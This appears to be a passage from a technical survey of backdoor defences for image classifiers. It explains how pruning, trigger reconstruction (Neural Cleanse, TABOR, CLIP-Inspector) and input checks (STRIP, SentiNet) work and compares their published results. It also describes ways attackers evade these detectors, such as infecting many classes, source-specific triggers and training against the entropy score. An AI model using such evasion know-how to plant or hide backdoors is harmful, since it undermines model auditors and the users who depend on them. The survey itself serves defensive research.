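Both defences assume that a backdoor sits in a few neurons. Fine-pruning works best if those neurons respond only to the trigger, so that clean images leave them inactive. ABS makes a weaker assumption, that stimulating at least one neuron on its own will expose the target class, even if other neurons take part in the backdoor. Liu, Lee and colleagues found between two and eight such neurons per network on average, and could reconstruct a working trigger from any of them.

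The ABS researchers tried to break their own assumption with three attacks that spread the backdoor across more neurons. One evened out the activations within each layer, and the other two reduced the difference between activations on clean and triggered images. They strengthened these constraints until clean accuracy had fallen by about three percentage points, or until the difference was almost gone. The attacks still succeeded every time, and ABS still found all the backdoors, but the tester had to examine the top 40 neurons instead of the top ten. The researchers acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack might need several neurons to act together, so that no single neuron would reveal the backdoor. Searching all combinations of neurons would take far too long.

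Pang and colleagues tested both defences against the same set of older and newer attacks. The table gives success rates before and after fine-pruning, calculated from the reductions they report.

| Attack | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 93.3 | 10.4 |
| Trigger computed for a chosen neuron | 99.9 | 13.4 |
| Trigger in random positions | 96.7 | 58.7 |
| Latent backdoor | 100 | 72.4 |
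| Trigger and network optimised together | 100 | 73.1 |

Fine-pruning stopped the two attacks from 2017 that rely on a fixed patch or a chosen neuron, and changed clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 0.4 points. It failed against the last two attacks in the table, and Pang and colleagues attribute this to those attacks optimising over all neurons instead of a selected few. They don't count the random-position attack among fine-pruning's failures, but that attack also succeeded more than half the time after fine-pruning.

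ABS did better on the same attacks. It gives each class an anomaly score, and scores above 2 are suspicious. The target class scored 3.02 for the BadNet, 2.88 for the latent backdoor and 3.15 for the joint optimisation. Stimulating the right neuron can therefore expose a backdoor that survives the removal of inactive neurons. However, when Pang and colleagues adapted the joint attack to evade ABS, its anomaly score fell, and larger triggers made evasion easier.

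In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) later measured how much clean and backdoor functions overlap. They removed one filter at a time from networks with six kinds of backdoor and recorded how much the loss increased on clean and triggered images. Some filters mattered for both, so a defender must either lose accuracy by pruning them or leave part of the backdoor in place. The researchers still believe that the two functions can be separated among the individual weights within a filter.

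Researchers have found that filters involved in the backdoor tend to have larger weights than their contribution to clean accuracy would suggest. A defender can look for this mismatch, but some newer attacks produce backdoor filters with small weights, which look like the unimportant filters found in any network.

In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest that pruning may not be the best approach. They base this on earlier measurements of how strongly each filter reacts to a trigger, in which most filters reacted at least a little and didn't fall into two groups.

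A backdoor can be simple even when it is spread across many neurons. In transformers, Karayalçin and colleagues removed most backdoors by blocking a single direction in activation space, which they found using triggered images. Such a direction can combine small contributions from hundreds of neurons, none of which would look unusual alone.

### How removal methods compare

Later methods choose the neurons to prune differently. Adversarial neuron pruning, for example, looks for small changes to the weights that cause the most errors on clean images, and removes the neurons most sensitive to these changes. Researchers had noticed that a backdoored network altered in this way tends to misclassify clean images as the backdoor's target class.

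*BackdoorBench* compares 16 defences against 12 attacks in 11,492 combinations of attack, defence, network, dataset and poisoning rate. Most of the defences easily removed the BadNet backdoor. The backdoor from another 2017 attack, which blends a picture over the whole image, resisted them on all four datasets. Adversarial neuron pruning did well on the three simpler datasets, but much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Activation clustering and spectral signatures were so ineffective that *BackdoorBench* advises against using them any more.

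After fine-tuning or fine-pruning with 5% of the training data, the attack's remaining success rate often rose with the poisoning rate but fell at the highest rates. The suggested reason is that heavy poisoning also reduces accuracy on clean images. At a 5% poisoning rate, one network already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning barely changed its weights. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the weights more, which also disrupted the backdoor.

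A repaired network can have a low attack success rate and still misclassify triggered images. On CIFAR-10 and road signs, most images that no longer received the attacker's label went back to their true class, but on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, many received another wrong label. A repaired road-sign classifier might stop labelling a triggered stop sign as a speed limit sign but still fail to recognise it as a stop sign.

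Dunnett and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 16 removal methods, eight attacks and 122,236 experiments. Performance varied considerably between settings, and most of the newer methods did not substantially improve on two early ones.

They also describe two investigations that found ordinary fine-tuning largely ineffective. In one, the size of the weights barely changed, and the researchers hypothesize that the network stays in the local minimum where it started, with the backdoor still in place. If so, this is the weakness that Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg warned about in 2018. The proposed remedies push the network further from that minimum, either by giving its last layer new random weights before fine-tuning or by training it to tolerate small changes in its weights.

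Clean training can even help an attacker. Jin and colleagues built a backdoor that returns when the user retrains the network on clean data. They tested it by retraining on new tasks, whereas fine-pruning removes part of the network and then retrains it on the original task, so the backdoor may not survive fine-pruning. But a user who fine-tunes a suspect model as a precaution could still make it less safe.

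## Neural Cleanse: reconstructing the trigger from the model

Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) is meant to detect whether a network has a backdoor and show what the trigger looks like, neither of which fine-pruning does. It needs the network and some correctly labelled clean images, but not the training data or any images with the trigger. It tests each class in turn, whereas ABS, which also reconstructs triggers, starts from a suspicious neuron.

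Neural Cleanse treats a backdoor as a shortcut to the target class. Making a clean network classify every picture as a speed-limit sign requires changing a large part of each picture, because other signs differ from speed-limit signs in many ways. In a network with a backdoor, adding the trigger, such as a sticker, is enough. If the trigger covers 16 pixels, the smallest change that sends every image to the target class can be no larger than 16 pixels. Other classes have no such limit and usually require much larger changes.

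### Searching for a mask and a pattern

For each class t, the defender looks for a mask m and a pattern d. The mask has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the pattern has a colour for each pixel. Together they turn a clean image x into

x′ = (1 − m)x + m d.

Where m is 1, the pattern replaces the original pixel. Where m is 0, the pixel stays as it was, and values in between mix the two. The defender then chooses m and d to minimise

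ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ‖m‖₁

over the clean images. The first term is the classification loss of the network f for class t. The second is the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of all its values, multiplied by a weight λ. An opaque patch of 4 by 4 pixels has an L1 norm of 16.

The attacks of the time used masks of only 0s and 1s, but Neural Cleanse also allows every value in between so that gradient descent can shrink the mask gradually. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the mask and pattern keep sending more than 99% of the images to class t. The same mask and pattern have to work on all the images, whereas an attacker usually computes an adversarial example for one image.

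This search produces a candidate trigger for every class, even in a clean network. A much smaller mask for one class than for the others is evidence of a backdoor.

### The outlier test

Suppose a network has ten classes, and the search gives masks with L1 norms of 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 100, 102, 105, 110 and 20. The test has four steps:

1. Find the median, which is 99.
2. Find how far each norm lies from 99. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 3.5.
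3. Multiply 3.5 by 1.4826, which gives 5.19. For normally distributed data, this factor makes the result comparable to a standard deviation.
4. Divide each class's distance from the median by 5.19 to get its anomaly score.

The class at 20 is 79 below the median, so its score is 79/5.19, or 15.2. Wang and colleagues flag scores above 2. They would not flag the class at 110, which scores 2.1, because only an unusually small mask suggests a backdoor.

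The median matters because an infected class would distort the mean. These ten norms have a mean of 91.7 and a standard deviation of 24.5. Most of that spread comes from the class at 20, which therefore lies only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean. Among ten values, none can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is.

Wang and colleagues write that a class with a score above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, which overstates the evidence. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre, so a network with 1,283 clean classes would have about 29 with scores above 2. Real mask sizes don't follow this distribution closely, but a threshold that works for ten classes may still flag too many clean ones in a network with a thousand.

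### Six networks with backdoors

Wang and colleagues trained four networks on poisoned data, as in BadNets, with a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They also tested two of the face networks that Liu and colleagues had altered at Purdue, one with a square trigger and one with a watermark. The attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time.

All six infected networks had an anomaly score above 3, and their clean versions all scored below 2. The paper shows most of the scores only in a chart, but it gives 3.91 for the YouTube face network. Wang and colleagues used training images for this search, and when they repeated it with half the test images, the scores fell in the same ranges.

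The table compares the original triggers with the ones the search recovered. The last column shows how much the neurons activated by the two triggers overlap. It is the number of neurons in the second-to-last layer that rank in the top 1% by importance for both triggers, divided by the number that do so for at least one.

| Network | Classes | Original trigger, L1 norm | Recovered trigger, L1 norm | Shared neurons |
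|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| German road signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| Faces of public figures (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Purdue faces, square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Purdue faces, watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

In the first four networks, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner as the original and looked roughly like it. Wang and colleagues describe the recovered PubFig trigger as slightly smaller, but its norm is 70% lower than the original's. Part of the original trigger may be enough to activate the backdoor, and the penalty on the mask removes the rest.

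In the two Purdue networks, the search found a pattern much smaller than the attacker's trigger and in a different place. It worked just as well but mostly relied on other neurons. Wang and colleagues suggest that strengthening chosen neurons also affects others. On this account, many patterns can activate the backdoor, and the search finds the smallest. Neural Cleanse can therefore identify the target class without showing what the attacker's sticker looks like.

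The test also flagged classes without a backdoor, 23 in the YouTube network and one in the Purdue network with the square. Wang and colleagues consider this harmless, because those classes really are easier to reach than most and patching them lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, a user checking the YouTube network would have 24 flagged classes to examine instead of one.

Neural Cleanse did much worse in an outside test. In *The TrojAI Software Framework*, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) generated a large set of MNIST networks with backdoors, and Neural Cleanse found anomalies in only about 18% of them.

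### Filtering, pruning and unlearning

Once the defender has a working trigger, they can use it against the backdoor. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of doing this.

The first is a filter that rejects any incoming image that strongly activates the neurons the recovered trigger activates most. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.7% of triggered images in the four BadNets-style networks. In the two Purdue networks it missed 4.3% and 28.5%, because the recovered and original triggers activate different neurons.

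The second is to prune the neurons that respond most differently to clean images and to images with the recovered trigger. In fine-pruning, the defender has to guess which neurons serve the backdoor from which ones are inactive on clean images. With the recovered trigger, the defender can measure this, and can stop pruning as soon as the trigger no longer works. On road signs, removing about 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer cut the attack's success to nearly zero but lowered clean accuracy by 5.1 points. The YouTube network has only 160 neurons in that layer, and pruning there lowered clean accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead worked on all four networks, with a loss of less than 0.8 points.

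Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons in the Purdue network with the square trigger. The recovered trigger then succeeded only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's original trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time. Defenders have only the recovered trigger to test with, so they would wrongly conclude that pruning had worked.

The third remedy, unlearning, trains the network to ignore the trigger. The defender takes a sample of clean images, adds the recovered trigger to 20% of them, keeps the correct labels, and trains the network on the whole sample for one pass. The table compares the results, in per cent, with those of training on clean images alone.

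| Network | Attack success before | After unlearning | After clean training only | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9 | 0.6 | 93.4 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| German road signs | 97.4 | 0.1 | 95.7 | 96.5 | 92.9 |
| YouTube faces | 97.2 | 6.7 | 95.1 | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| PubFig faces | 97.0 | 6.1 | 93.3 | 95.7 | 97.4 |
| Purdue faces, square | 99.9 | 3.7 | 10.9 | 70.8 | 79.2 |
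| Purdue faces, watermark | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 78.8 |

Unlearning worked on all six networks, including the two whose triggers the search had not reproduced. The recovered trigger made little difference for the Purdue networks, though, because training on clean images alone removed most or all of the backdoor. Wang and colleagues think this is because the attack depends on a few retuned neurons, which such training can reset. In the other four networks, training on clean images barely weakened the backdoor, so removing it required the recovered trigger.

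The road-sign network's clean accuracy fell by 3.6 points, but training on clean data alone lowered it by 4.5 points, so the drop seems to come from the brief retraining and not from the trigger.

Unlearning needs more data than detection does. Wang and colleagues used 10% of the training set (about 37,500 pictures for the YouTube network) and the whole training set for PubFig. A user who has only a small test set may be able to find the backdoor but not remove it this way.

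### Larger triggers, more targets, fewer sources

The shortcut argument depends on three assumptions: the trigger is small, only one class is infected, and the trigger works on every image. Wang and colleagues tested attacks that break each of them.

Neural Cleanse tested larger triggers by enlarging the white square on road signs from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, a quarter of the image. Beyond 14 by 14, or 19% of the image, the infected class needed as large a mask as the others, so its score fell below the detection threshold. The limit was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for YouTube faces. With more classes, it generally takes a larger change to send every image to an uninfected class, so larger triggers can still be detected.

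An attacker can also infect several classes, each with its own trigger. If enough classes are infected, small masks are no longer unusual and the outlier test fails. If five of the ten classes in the earlier example had norms of 20 and the others 100, 100, 102, 105 and 110, the median would be 60 and the median absolute deviation 40. Each infected class would then score only 0.67. In the experiments, the test remained reliable with up to eight of 43 road-sign classes infected, three of ten digits, 24 of 65 public figures and 375 of 1,283 YouTube faces.

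The search still recovered the correct triggers in these road-sign networks, so a cautious user could inspect the candidates by eye. The user could also unlearn the candidate trigger for every class without deciding which were real. When all 43 classes had backdoors, unlearning reduced average attack success to 2.8%.

A single search can miss triggers when several target the same class. Wang and colleagues tested this on road signs with nine triggers, which were white squares in different positions, all with the same target label. Each search found only one trigger, but three rounds of searching and unlearning brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

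The standard search misses a trigger that works only on one source class, such as a sticker that affects only stop signs, because it looks for a change that works on every class. The defender has to search each pair of source and target classes separately. This method detected a backdoor between two digits, but ten classes have 90 pairs. The YouTube network has more than 1.6 million, and at the 14.6 seconds per search that Wang and colleagues report, checking them all would take about nine months on one graphics processor. They suggest that testing groups of classes together could greatly reduce this time, but leave it to future work.

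### DeepInspect, TABOR and a better measure of size

Two methods from 2019 were designed to correct weaknesses in Neural Cleanse. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) is meant to work without clean images or a separate search for each class. It first reconstructs images from the network, as Liu and colleagues did for their attack, then trains a single generator network that turns random noise and a class label into a trigger for that class. The training rewards triggers that make the network predict the requested class and penalises large ones. DeepInspect then applies an outlier test to the trigger sizes.

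DeepInspect's generator takes a fixed amount of time to train, so the method is faster than Neural Cleanse only when there are many classes. Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times as fast on ten digits and 1.2 times as fast on 43 road signs, but DeepInspect was 5.3 times as fast on 1,000 ImageNet classes and 9.7 times as fast on the 2,622 faces. DeepInspect detected all five infected networks in the main test and raised no false alarms.

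Chen, Fu and colleagues also tested a trigger that sends digits to a random member of a group of target classes. Neural Cleanse missed the trigger when the group had three, five or seven classes, while DeepInspect missed it only with seven. But they ran both methods on reconstructed pictures, which Neural Cleanse was not designed for. On clean data, the two methods performed about equally well.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, looked at the wrong triggers that the search produces. Some were very large or consisted of scattered pixels. Others were compact but covered the sign itself, so the network failed because it could no longer see the object. Even correct ones often included unnecessary pixels around the real trigger. TABOR adds a penalty to the search for each of these faults:

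- one for large masks;
- one for masks whose values change abruptly between neighbouring pixels;
- one that applies if the network can't recognise the object after the defender blanks out the masked area;
- one that applies if the trigger on its own, without the rest of the picture, doesn't produce the target class.

TABOR also replaces mask size in the outlier test with a score that combines size, scatter and how well the candidate passes these checks. Guo, Wang and colleagues compared TABOR with Neural Cleanse on road signs, using 20 combinations of trigger shape, size and corner. They scored how closely each recovered trigger covered the real one from 0 to 1, and TABOR did better on 18 of the 20. For a white 8 by 8 square in the bottom right corner, TABOR scored 0.97 and Neural Cleanse 0.58.

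They report that Neural Cleanse often failed to detect the backdoor and flagged a clean road-sign network. This conflicts with the original paper, in which Wang and colleagues detected white squares of up to 14 by 14 pixels using the same dataset and a network of the same basic design. The outcome probably depends on details such as how λ changes during the search, which are hard to tune without known examples. TABOR has six weights like λ, but adjusts them automatically. It also assumes that the trigger is a simple shape in a corner, so its penalty for covering the object could make it harder to find a trigger such as a pair of sunglasses.

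Pixel Backdoor, a method from 2022, changed how trigger size is measured. Neural Cleanse uses the L1 norm, so it treats 16 fully replaced pixels the same as 160 pixels that are each one-tenth replaced. Counting the changed pixels would distinguish the two, but a count changes in whole-number jumps and so provides no useful gradient for gradient descent. As Tao and colleagues explain, Pixel Backdoor represents each pixel's change with two smooth curves, one for brightening and one for darkening. The curves level off at their ends, so their sum can approximate the count.

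None of these measures fully separates the trigger from the ordinary features of the target class. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) points out that the trigger and ordinary features both contribute to the target class's score, while the scores of other classes come only from ordinary features. If the attacker poisoned little of the training data, the trigger's contribution may be too small to make the target class stand out. The proposed method suppresses each class's own features during the search. This greatly reduces the scores of non-target classes, but the target class keeps the part of its score that comes from the trigger.

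### Triggers that cover the whole image

A large trigger is easy to see if it is a white square, but not if it changes every pixel by a tiny amount. Suppose an attacker shifts each pixel in a 224 by 224 image by 4 of the 255 brightness levels. Reproducing this with a mask and a pattern requires every mask value to be at least 4/255, even if the pattern is pure black or white. Over 50,176 pixels, the mask's L1 norm is therefore at least 787, compared with 576 for the visible square in the PubFig network.

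The shortcut still exists, but it is no longer short by this measure, so the target class will not necessarily have a small mask. The penalty also pushes the search away from the real trigger. According to Jindal and colleagues, methods designed to find a small patch tend to give a few pixels extreme values instead. A trigger that warps the image is even harder to reconstruct, because the change to each pixel depends on the pixels around it, and no fixed pattern can reproduce that in every image. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) found Neural Cleanse weak against WaNet, the warping attack.

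One response is to widen the search. *UNICORN* (2023) also searches for a transformation of the image and its inverse, and places the mask and pattern in the transformed version. A change that covers every pixel of the original image may be only a small patch in the transformed one. The choice of what to search for still matters. *BEAGLE* (2023) shows that an inversion method that works against one attack may fail against another if the defender doesn't know which kind to expect.

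The CLIP-Inspector detector of 2026 drops the small mask altogether. Jindal and colleagues designed it for prompt tuning, in which a provider adapts CLIP by training only a small added network. For each class c, it searches for a pattern δ that it adds to the whole image and that may change no pixel by more than 4/255. The search maximises the average of

l_c(x + δ) − max l_k(x + δ),

where l_c is the score of class c and the maximum is over all the other classes k. A class is suspicious if the search lowers its loss easily and the resulting pattern works on images the search hasn't used. The defender needs 1,000 unlabelled pictures, which can show unrelated objects.

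Jindal and colleagues tested 50 prompt-tuned models, 10 clean and 40 with backdoors. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 correctly, but labelling every model as backdoored would have been correct for 40. A fairer measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. CLIP-Inspector had an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor and 0.495 for Neural Cleanse, which is no better than guessing. The table shows how often each method identified the target class.

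| Attack | CLIP-Inspector | Pixel Backdoor | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP (faint computed pattern) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Blended picture | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| SIBA (sparse, nearly invisible pattern) | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| WaNet (warping) | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Innocent classes flagged, all attacks | 2 | 45 | 121 |

None of these attacks used the small opaque patch that Neural Cleanse was built to find. CLIP-Inspector's three errors occurred on datasets of aircraft types, textures and satellite images, where the classes look alike and the models were often inaccurate even without a trigger. The researchers also searched only 50 candidate classes per model and made sure the target was among them. A real auditor could guarantee that only by searching every class.

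Jindal and colleagues then tested CLIP-Inspector against an attacker who knows about the method and trains the model to respond only to the exact trigger, not to close approximations. CLIP-Inspector still detected the backdoor reliably, and this training lowered the attack's success by 30% to 40% on average. Unlearning also worked with these faint patterns. Across all the attacks, it cut average success from 84.4% to 6.1% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

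### The cost of one search per class

Neural Cleanse repeats its search for every class, so its running time grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Larger images and networks also slow each search. The first four running times in the table come from *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), and the last two come from Wang and colleagues, who used different hardware.

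| Task | Classes | Time for a full scan with Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 4 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 6 minutes |
| German road signs | 43 | 73 minutes |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | more than 24 hours |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 5.2 hours |
| Purdue faces | 2,622 | up to 17 days |

The YouTube network took less time than the TinyImageNet network despite having six times as many classes, probably because it is small and takes small images as input.

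Wang and colleagues shortened the search by stopping it early, because the ranking of the classes by mask size settles after about ten steps and the remaining steps only refine the masks. They then finished the search for just the 100 classes with the smallest masks and another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread. On the YouTube network, this took 1.3 hours instead of 5.2 and gave almost the same anomaly score, 3.92. CLIP-Inspector needs only 32 steps per class. It scanned 50 classes in under an hour on one processor, compared with six hours for Neural Cleanse and eight for Pixel Backdoor. At that rate, CLIP-Inspector would still take up to 20 hours to scan all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

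Memory can also be a problem, because the search has to trace gradients through the whole network back to the pixels. *LoRA as Oracle* reports that the search used 8.2 times as much graphics memory as the paper's own LoRA-based method on a DenseNet, but about the same amount on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer.

Yu and colleagues' DFBScanner looks for backdoors without searching for a trigger. It examines only the weights and biases of the network's last layer, which produce the class scores. For a trigger to make the network choose the target class, training has to make that class's weights respond more strongly to the trigger's features, or raise the class's bias. Which of these happens depends on the attack and the architecture, so DFBScanner uses up to 62 statistics, such as the average weight, its spread and the bias. It combines the useful ones into a score for each class and compares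 the result with the average for networks without backdoors.

DFBScanner detected 97.2% of the backdoors in a test on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks, and wrongly flagged 1.0% of the clean ones. It took about a millisecond per network. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean networks, it detected the same share of backdoors but wrongly flagged 4.2% of the clean networks. The paper's abstract gives only the 1.0% false-positive rate.

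Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 13.8% of the clean networks in the smaller set. Yu and colleagues report that it detected 45.3% of the backdoors, but their results for the separate datasets combine to 58.3%. It found all 20 MNIST backdoors, which were ordinary BadNets patches, after the researchers had tuned its threshold for each dataset and architecture. Karra and colleagues' 18% came from the same dataset, so the method's performance seems to depend heavily on how the user sets it up and how the attacker trained the backdoor.

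DFBScanner's speed also depends on preparation. Yu and colleagues first chose its statistics and thresholds using 160 clean networks and 864 infected ones, trained on the same datasets as the test networks. A user with an unusual architecture would have to train a similar collection. The scan also doesn't produce a trigger, so the user can't inspect it or make the network unlearn it. But the scan does identify the most suspicious class, and a user could run a trigger search on that class alone instead of on all 200.

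## STRIP: checking each image as it arrives

A user can still check incoming images after deploying a network. Neural Cleanse can filter them too, but only after the user has searched the network for a trigger. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a check that needs neither a search nor access to the weights. The check relies on the trigger's strength. A good trigger makes the network assign the target label to any image, so it should still do so when the user distorts the rest of the image.

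### Blending in other images

When an image arrives, STRIP makes N copies and blends each one with a different clean image that the user has kept. The network then classifies all the blends.

Gao and colleagues demonstrated this on a digit network with a backdoor that makes it classify any digit as a 7 when a small square is in the corner. They blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the network's predictions varied. When they added the square to the same 8 and repeated the test, the network predicted 7 every time.

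STRIP measures this with entropy. If the network gives blend n a probability y_i for each of the M classes, the entropy of that prediction in bits is

H_n = −Σ y_i log₂ y_i,

and the score of the incoming image is the average over all the blends:

H = (1/N) Σ H_n.

Suppose there are ten classes and the network gives one of them a probability of 0.99. The other nine share the remaining 0.01, or about 0.0011 each. The likely class contributes 0.014 bits and the other nine together contribute 0.098, so the entropy is about 0.11 bits. If all ten classes are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which is the maximum. The entropy should be close to zero for a triggered image and much higher for a clean one.

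The formula averages the uncertainty within each prediction and ignores whether the predictions agree, so it doesn't quite measure what the demonstration shows. If the network gave a probability of 0.99 to a different digit for each of ten blends, the score would still be 0.11 bits, even though all ten answers differed. (Averaging the ten predictions before taking the entropy would give 3.32 bits.) So STRIP works only if blending leaves the network unsure about clean images. This is a weakness on handwritten digits, where clean images averaged only about 0.2 bits, compared with about 1 bit on CIFAR-10.

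### A threshold from clean images

The user has no triggered images, so they have to set the threshold from clean ones. They score many clean images, treat the scores as normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and decide what share of clean images they are willing to reject. For 1%, the threshold is μ − 2.33σ. In one CIFAR-10 test, μ was 0.97 and σ was 0.30, which gives a threshold of about 0.27. STRIP flags any image that scores at or below the threshold.

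A false rejection is a clean image that STRIP flags, and a false acceptance is a triggered image that it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces false rejections but risks more false acceptances. The table gives the results for a false rejection rate of 1%, with 100 blends per image.

| Task and trigger | Average clean score (bits) | Threshold (bits) | False acceptance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
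| Digits, small square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85 |
| Digits, heart the size of the image | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0 |
| German road signs, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0 |

At a 1% false rejection rate, STRIP's average false acceptance rate was below 1%. Gao and colleagues write that this was always the case, but with the square trigger on digits, STRIP missed about 37 of 2,000 triggered images (1.85%). Rejecting 3% of clean digits would have cut the misses to 0.75%. In a further test on CIFAR-10, most of the triggered images that passed the check were harmless because the classifier no longer gave them the target label.

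Even a 1% false rejection rate can be a burden. A system that classifies 10,000 clean pictures a day would raise about 100 false alarms. If an attacker submitted one triggered picture that day, about 99% of the alarms would be false.

### What the user needs, and what STRIP leaves open

STRIP needs the network's class probabilities, not just its answer, and a small set of clean images, which don't have to be labelled. It also needs N extra predictions for every picture, one for each blend. Ten blends were enough on road signs, and the check added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 milliseconds the ordinary prediction took. To choose N without any triggered images, the user can increase it until the spread of the clean scores stops changing much.

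An attacker can evade Neural Cleanse by infecting many classes, but this doesn't work against STRIP, which doesn't compare classes with one another. Gao and colleagues put ten triggers into one CIFAR-10 network, each with its own target class. At a false rejection rate of 0.5%, STRIP missed at most 0.1% of the triggered images for any target class.

But STRIP can't show whether a model is safe before anyone uses it. Even after a month of normal scores, the model may have a backdoor that its attacker hasn't used yet. A flagged image is evidence of a backdoor, but the flag doesn't reveal the image's true class. If a car's software rejects an image of a stop sign because of a sticker on the sign, it still has to determine whether the car should stop.

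### SentiNet: moving the suspicious region

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed a different check on incoming images. It uses Grad-CAM, which traces gradients back through the network to map the parts of a picture that contributed most to the predicted class. SentiNet cuts out the most important region and pastes it onto other clean images. If the network assigns most of them a new class with high confidence, the region probably contains a trigger.

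A pasted region can also change the network's answer just by covering the object. SentiNet therefore pastes a meaningless pattern in the same place and measures how far the network's confidence falls. A large fall suggests that the answer changed because the object was covered, not because of the region's content.

Gao and colleagues report that SentiNet missed 5.74% of triggered images on average and wrongly flagged 6.04% of clean ones, although those tests used different datasets from STRIP's. Unlike STRIP, SentiNet shows the user where the suspected trigger is, but it needs the trigger to sit in one small region. A large trigger covers so much of the other images it is pasted onto that SentiNet can't separate the trigger's effect from the effect of covering them.

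### Triggers that depend on the picture

STRIP can also detect large triggers. Gao and colleagues blended a Hello Kitty picture over whole CIFAR-10 images at 70% transparency, and STRIP still separated all the triggered images from the clean ones. The margin was narrow, with the highest triggered score at 0.0024 bits and the lowest clean score at 0.0035. When they used a small trigger at 90% transparency, STRIP missed only 0.1% of the triggered images.

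STRIP needs a trigger strong enough to survive blending. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) reports that STRIP separates images with strong triggers from clean ones, but that their scores overlap substantially when the attacker weakens the trigger.

Both STRIP and SentiNet also rely on the trigger working on any image, whereas source-specific triggers work mainly on images from chosen classes. Gao and colleagues trained a model with such a trigger, which made it classify images from seven CIFAR-10 classes as horses 98.2% of the time, but only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Blending a ship into a triggered image may therefore weaken the trigger's effect as well as obscure the picture. The triggered images still tended to have lower scores than clean ones, but Gao and colleagues concede that a user without triggered examples could not reliably detect them.

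*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this weakness when it tested STRIP against nine attacks. It used AUROC to measure how well STRIP tells triggered images from clean ones, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. Against a source-specific attack, STRIP scored 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on road signs.

An attacker can also give every image its own trigger. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) reports that such images had much higher entropy under STRIP than those from other attacks. Grad-CAM failed to find the trigger regions, so SentiNet could not cut them out.

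Studies disagree on whether STRIP detects another image-specific attack. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) trains the network to ignore a trigger made for a different picture. Blending changes the picture, so the trigger no longer matches, and in the paper's tests triggered images had entropies similar to those of clean ones. Yet Le and colleagues found that STRIP detected this attack almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10. The results may differ because the teams blended images at different strengths. A light blend could leave the picture close enough to the original for its trigger to match.

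Someone who controls the training can attack the entropy score directly. Gao and colleagues tried this by adding randomly labelled blends of triggered and clean images to the training set. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, and triggered images no longer scored lower than clean ones. But clean images now always scored above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32, instead of about 1. A user who knows what scores to expect would notice the increase, but a subtler attack might cause a smaller one.

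TED++ is one defence against source-specific triggers. It compares an image's activations at every layer with those of a few clean images, and flags the image if its sequence of activations is unlike theirs. With five clean images per class, it had an AUROC of 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on road signs against the source-specific attack that defeated STRIP. But it needs full access to the network, so someone who sees only a model's outputs can't use it.

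### Removing the trigger from the picture

Two methods from 2026 keep STRIP's limited access but try to clean the image instead of rejecting it, so that the network can still give the right answer. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, call theirs TRIM. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the picture into regions with a separate segmentation model.
2. Set aside regions that cover more than a quarter of the picture, which are probably the main object or the background.
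3. Erase each remaining region in turn, fill the gap to match its surroundings, and see whether the network's answer changes.
4. Fill in all the regions that changed the answer, and classify the repaired picture.

Like SentiNet, TRIM searches for the region that decides the prediction, but it removes the region instead of moving it. It needs only the predicted label and no clean images. To save time, it stores the result for each region it tests and reuses that result for similar regions.

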